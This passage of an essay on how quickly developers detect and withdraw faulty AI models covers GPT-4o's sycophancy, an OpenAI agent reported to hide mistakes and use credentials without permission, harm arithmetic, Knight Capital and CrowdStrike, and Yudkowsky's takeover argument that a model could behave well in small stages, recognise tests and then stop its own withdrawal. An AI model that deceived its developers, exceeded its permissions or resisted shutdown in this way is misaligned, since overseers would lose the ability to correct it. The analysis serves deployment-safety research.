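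| Claude's errors in ranking tokens, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 10 days (Haiku 3.5), 18 days (Opus 3) |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning default, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 34 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | Over 1 week | Unknown | Unknown | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | Up to 4 days | Unknown | Unknown | 4 days |
| OpenAI's research agent, September 2026 | 12 minutes | About 2.5 hours, with execution | Unknown | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

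For products in public use, the total time to withdrawal ranged from under a day to about six weeks. Companies usually acted quickly once they had recognised a conspicuous fault. Google paused Gemini's images of people a day after acknowledging the problem, and xAI disabled Grok's account the same day it recognised the fault. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours and began rolling the model back the next day.

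Detection took longer than the other two stages combined in the Gemini case and probably in the case of the misdirected Claude requests. It also made up about three-fifths of the GPT-4o response time. Faster rollback systems would have saved little time in any of these three cases. In the research agent case, by contrast, the alert came within minutes and almost all the delay came afterwards.

None of these companies had to cut off businesses that had built on its model. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, Claude kept running throughout, and few businesses probably depended on Tay. Anthropic did take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely offline in June 2026, but it was obeying a government directive, so the case doesn't show how quickly a company finds a fault and decides to act on it.

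### Cases that are missing

Companies do not have to publish every withdrawal, and many probably go unreported. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, and if it had reversed the update before users complained, outsiders might never have known. Anthropic said it shared more technical detail than usual in 2025 because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

Missing cases could bias the times in either direction. A company that notices a fault in an early stage and reverses the change within an hour has little need to explain it publicly, so the record may leave out many of the fastest withdrawals. It also leaves out every fault nobody has found yet.

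Undiscovered faults could make the average response time look much shorter than it is. Suppose developers release ten faulty models on the same day, then withdraw five after two days and the other five after 200 days. Someone who collects the records on day 100 finds only the first five withdrawals and calculates an average response time of two days. The average for all ten is 101 days.

OpenAI may now publish more cases. In September 2026 it introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). It published its report on the research agent five days after the incident. But the company still decides which behaviour is concerning enough to report.

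The published cases also tend to involve faults that people easily notice. People need no special knowledge to object to a chatbot that praises Hitler, and users could post screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery. But a customer who reads an invented refund rule will often believe it. If the GPT-4o update had given slightly wrong advice about medicines instead of too many compliments, OpenAI might have seen nothing unusual in the weekend's feedback.

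The faults in Claude were less obvious than Grok's or GPT-4o's, and most of them lasted much longer. Many of the people affected were programmers, who use Claude for hours a day and can see when its code stops working, so detection could take even longer when users can't check an answer. Once a fault is detected, though, a company might decide and act faster if the fault endangered lives than if it only annoyed people.

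Most of the withdrawal times come from the companies themselves, which choose the start and end points. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update starts with the rollout on 24 April, but people in the A/B test had used the update earlier, on dates OpenAI did not give. Counting from the first test user would make the response time longer than five days, though very few people would have been exposed at the beginning.

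How long Grok's faulty version was in use depends on what caused the fault, which is disputed. xAI blamed a code change made late on 7 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to new instructions that xAI had given Grok over the 4 July weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If those instructions were responsible, the faulty version was in use for at least a day and a half before xAI disabled the account, more than twice as long as the official 16 hours.

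Anthropic's faults of 2025 have several possible end dates. A notice quoted by Willison gives 5 August to 4 September as the dates of the misdirected requests and describes the incident as resolved. In its later account, Anthropic says that it deployed the fix on 4 September and that the fix had reached all its own services by 16 September. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had taken measures against every identified cause, and it marked the whole incident as resolved on 17 September. Counting from 5 August, the response took 30, 38, 42 or 43 days, depending on the end date chosen. None of these figures includes the time Amazon's customers waited for the rest of the fix.

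## How fast a withdrawal would have to be

Past withdrawals took from under a day to about six weeks. Whether that was fast enough depends on how quickly the harm grew. Taking six weeks to withdraw a writing assistant with a minor style flaw would do little harm, but even a day would be too slow for an agent that empties bank accounts, because it can ruin people within an hour.

### Adding up the harm

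The total harm from a faulty model is the harm rate times the exposure, summed over the response time, plus the residue. Counted in days, that is

H = h₁N₁ + h₂N₂ + … + h_T N_T + R.

Here N₁ is the number of people the model affects on the first day, and h₁ is the average harm it does to each of them that day. T is the response time in days, and R is the harm the residue does after the withdrawal.

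Suppose the faulty customer-service model reaches 50,000 people a day and costs each of them 10 cents a day. Customers lose $20,000 over a four-day response. If saved replies with invented refund rules cost them another $3,000 after the withdrawal, the total is $23,000. A smaller stage would have lowered N, a filter on refund answers would have lowered h, a quicker withdrawal would have lowered T, and deleting the saved replies would have lowered R.

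OpenAI took about five days from the start of the rollout to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the update reached everyone only on the second day. That left about four days of full exposure, with two spent detecting the problem, one deciding what to do and one rolling the update back. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so exposure over those four days was at most 500 million × 4 = 2 billion user-days. The real figure was lower because many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day and some got the old version back before others.

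At a 1% stage, exposure over the same four days would have been at most 20 million user-days. OpenAI could have kept the update at that stage for 400 days before exposure matched four days at full size. An instant rollback would have prevented only the last of the four days of exposure, a quarter of the total.

User-days measure exposure, and most people who received a few extra compliments were not harmed. But if one user-day in a million had led to something serious, such as a person in a crisis acting on bad encouragement, 2 billion user-days would have produced 2,000 such cases, and the 1% stage 20.

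### When the harm doubles every day

Harm can also grow from day to day, for instance when users show one another how to misuse a model. If daily harm starts at 1 unit and doubles each day, the total over the first four days is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, more than half of it on the fourth day. By the fifth day, daily harm is 16 times what it was on the first.

An instant rollback now prevents 8 of the 15 units, or 53%, instead of a quarter. Instant detection shortens the response by two days and prevents 12 units, or 80%. Saving a day in execution prevents as much harm as saving a day in detection, since either ends the harm a day sooner. But detection usually takes longest, so there is more time to save there.

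Early detection also lets the developer slow the growth in harm while it decides what to do. If a filter added after the second day keeps daily harm at that day's level, the harm over four days totals 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 units, the same as with an instant rollback.

A small stage gives a developer much less extra time to withdraw a model when harm grows exponentially. At a 1% stage, harm that doubles daily takes about ten and a half days to match four days of full release, while steady harm takes 400 days. A developer that keeps a model at 1% for two weeks because "hardly anyone has it" could therefore cause more harm than one that releases it to everyone and withdraws it after four days.

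### Slow, fast and immediate harm

Persuasion and bad advice mostly do harm slowly. If a model with a million users changes the vote of one user in 10,000 each week, it changes 100 votes in a week and 5,200 in a year. Withdrawing the model within a week prevents nearly all of this, provided the election hasn't happened yet. Noticing the effect is harder, because nobody could spot something so small by reading conversations one at a time.

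Agents that attack computer systems can do harm much faster. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, typically broke into a hardened simulated company network in less than a day (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). One person can also run many agents at once. If 1,000 agents each broke into one network a day, they would get into 4,000 networks if the response took four days and about 40 if it took an hour. People can rarely investigate, agree and act within an hour, so a response that fast would have to be at least partly automatic.

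Some harm is complete after a single answer, as when a model tells a stranger how to make a pathogen more infectious. Almost all of that harm remains after the model is withdrawn, so even a fast withdrawal helps only if it comes before the first disclosure.

Suppose a model makes such a disclosure on average once every 100 million user-days, independently each time. The table compares steady harm, doubling harm and the chance of at least one disclosure, based on GPT-4o's 500 million users and four-day release. That chance is calculated in the same way as the chance of seeing a rare fault in early testing. The first two rows show harm as a share of the harm a full four-day release would cause.

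| | Full release | Instant execution | Instant detection | 1% stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | 100% | 75% | 50% | 1% |
| Harm that doubles daily | 100% | 47% | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one disclosure | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 18% |

An 18% chance is still far too high if the disclosure could lead to mass deaths. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to end the 1% stage after about five hours. The developer would do better to make the disclosure much rarer before the rollout starts.

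### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Ordinary software has already failed faster than its owners could respond. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August its automated system for sending orders to the market malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

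Knight had installed new software in stages, a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had an old, disused program on it. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old program. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old program, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and so kept sending more orders. Knight's system made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

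The stages didn't reveal the mistake because the trading scheme for which Knight had written the software started only on 1 August. Knight had another chance to catch it before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading.

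Engineers then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This rollback made things worse, because those servers started running the old program too.

The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff could have disconnected it without understanding the fault. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

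### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike makes software that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a data file that crashed Windows computers. It reversed the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. This was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

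CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that came online after 05:27 but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that by 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running its software were online again.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not do this with files like the faulty one, which describe new kinds of threat, because it wanted to respond to attackers quickly. An automatic checker should have rejected the file but had a bug. CrowdStrike trusted the checker partly because four earlier files of the same kind had caused no trouble.

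A small first stage would have helped far more than a faster reversal. The fault crashed computers as soon as they loaded the file, so CrowdStrike would have noticed it almost immediately. If the file had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. To keep the number that low through speed alone, CrowdStrike would have had to reverse the update within about 47 seconds, assuming that computers received it at an even rate. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such files gradually, starting with a canary group.

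### Failures that prevent their own correction

CrowdStrike's customers could at least repair crashed computers in person. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes a failure on Mars, where nobody could do that. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 they sent it an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

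In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Such a system could stop people from switching it off, or kill them. The developer would then no longer control T in the formula, so the sum might never end.

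Yudkowsky also uses the fall of France in 1940 to show how a defence can depend on speed. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly fortified because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it. They planned to move troops there in the meantime. The Germans got through too quickly for that plan to work, and France could not go back and improve its defences. A commenter on the post generalised from these cases that control fails when a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it.

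A staged rollout is supposed to reveal faults early. Yudkowsky doubts that it can, because developers can safely experiment only on AI that isn't yet able to overpower them. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, since a clever thief would pay back the ten. A capable model might likewise behave well in a small first stage because it has worked out that misbehaving that early would gain it nothing.

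This is a good reason not to rely on withdrawal for a model that might be able to prevent it. It doesn't show that developers will build such a model, or that the model would want to resist. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

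### Do small failures teach enough?

People who favour gradual deployment expect smaller failures to come first and to teach developers how to avoid larger ones. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 post quoted related arguments that several researchers had made in response to his earlier writing. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment through trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to fix the problem. Joe Carlsmith points out that people can still learn from failures that don't threaten humanity's existence.

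Yudkowsky agrees that people learn something from early failures but doubts that they learn enough. The disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which cannot be measured from the examples of the lander and the French army.

GPT-4o is a fair example of a small failure that a developer learned from. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It also acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtler problems.

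Knight Capital learned much less from its small failure. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The later disaster cost it about 61 times as much. The SEC criticised Knight for trying to prevent only the exact problem that had already happened.

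Developers can also draw the wrong lesson from a run of successes, as CrowdStrike did from its four harmless files. Marks's suggestion works only if models deceive clumsily before they deceive skilfully, and developers recognise the clumsy attempts. OpenAI did at least notice that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

Developers would also have to keep learning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that developers who survive the first dangerous release still face the next one. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one in 50 models is about 39%. If developers learn enough to halve the risk each time, the total chance stays below 2% however many models they release. But if they learn more slowly, so that the risk from the nth model shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, a failure is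 still certain in the long run, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

### Making society better at absorbing failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on society's resilience, its ability to withstand failures and recover from them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that high-stakes fields adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons. One of their examples is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital where doctors still examine patients themselves can cope with such a tool while someone works out what is wrong with it.

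Slow adoption gives less protection once a product is in place. Companies may have taken years to choose CrowdStrike's software, but a faulty update reached millions of their computers in 78 minutes. OpenAI likewise sent its GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users in about a day. A hospital that spends five years deciding whether to trust a served model could receive a different version overnight, unless its contract lets it refuse or delay updates.

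*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle of noticing a danger, working out a response and putting it into effect, and argues that a society becomes more resilient as it gets better at this. The cycle could take a year for a problem such as misleading medical advice, which is acceptable if the harm builds slowly, but only defences already in place will help against a fast attack.

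Such defences can be very effective because they don't require anyone to diagnose the fault. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to an automatic stop, trading could have ended long before the engineers found the missed server. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation that used them alongside Windows could keep some of its work going. But neither defence would answer Yudkowsky and Soares if an AI system could disable the automatic stop and attack every kind of computer.

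### A fault that shows only after wide release

Some faults exist only once a model has many users. Suppose a savings adviser tells all its users on the same day to sell $100 of one company's shares. This may be reasonable advice for any one customer. At a 1% stage, 500,000 users sell $50 million worth, which the market absorbs. After full release, 50 million users sell $5 billion worth, and the price collapses.

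Smaller steps between stages can limit the harm from this fault, even though a small first stage can't reveal it. Suppose the share price starts to fall noticeably when 10% of users sell, or $500 million worth. A developer that goes straight from 1% of users to everyone finds out when sales are $5 billion. A developer that doubles the group each time, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and then 16%, finds out when sales are $800 million and can withdraw the model then. It has to be watching the share price, because customers' ratings of the advice will look fine.

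Outside defences also help. Many stock exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and they do not need to know that an AI model caused the sales. Customers who sold at a low price may still have lost money, but the developer can correct or withdraw the model before the next day's trading.

Suppose instead that the model behaves well until it has enough users to take control of the systems that could switch it off. Smaller steps would not help, because every stage would look safe until the one at which withdrawal stops working. The developer would need other evidence, such as a weaker model that tried the same thing and failed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it might catch such a plan early enough to make the failure recoverable. If it did, the developer could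 stop at the 1% stage, before the model had done anything wrong.
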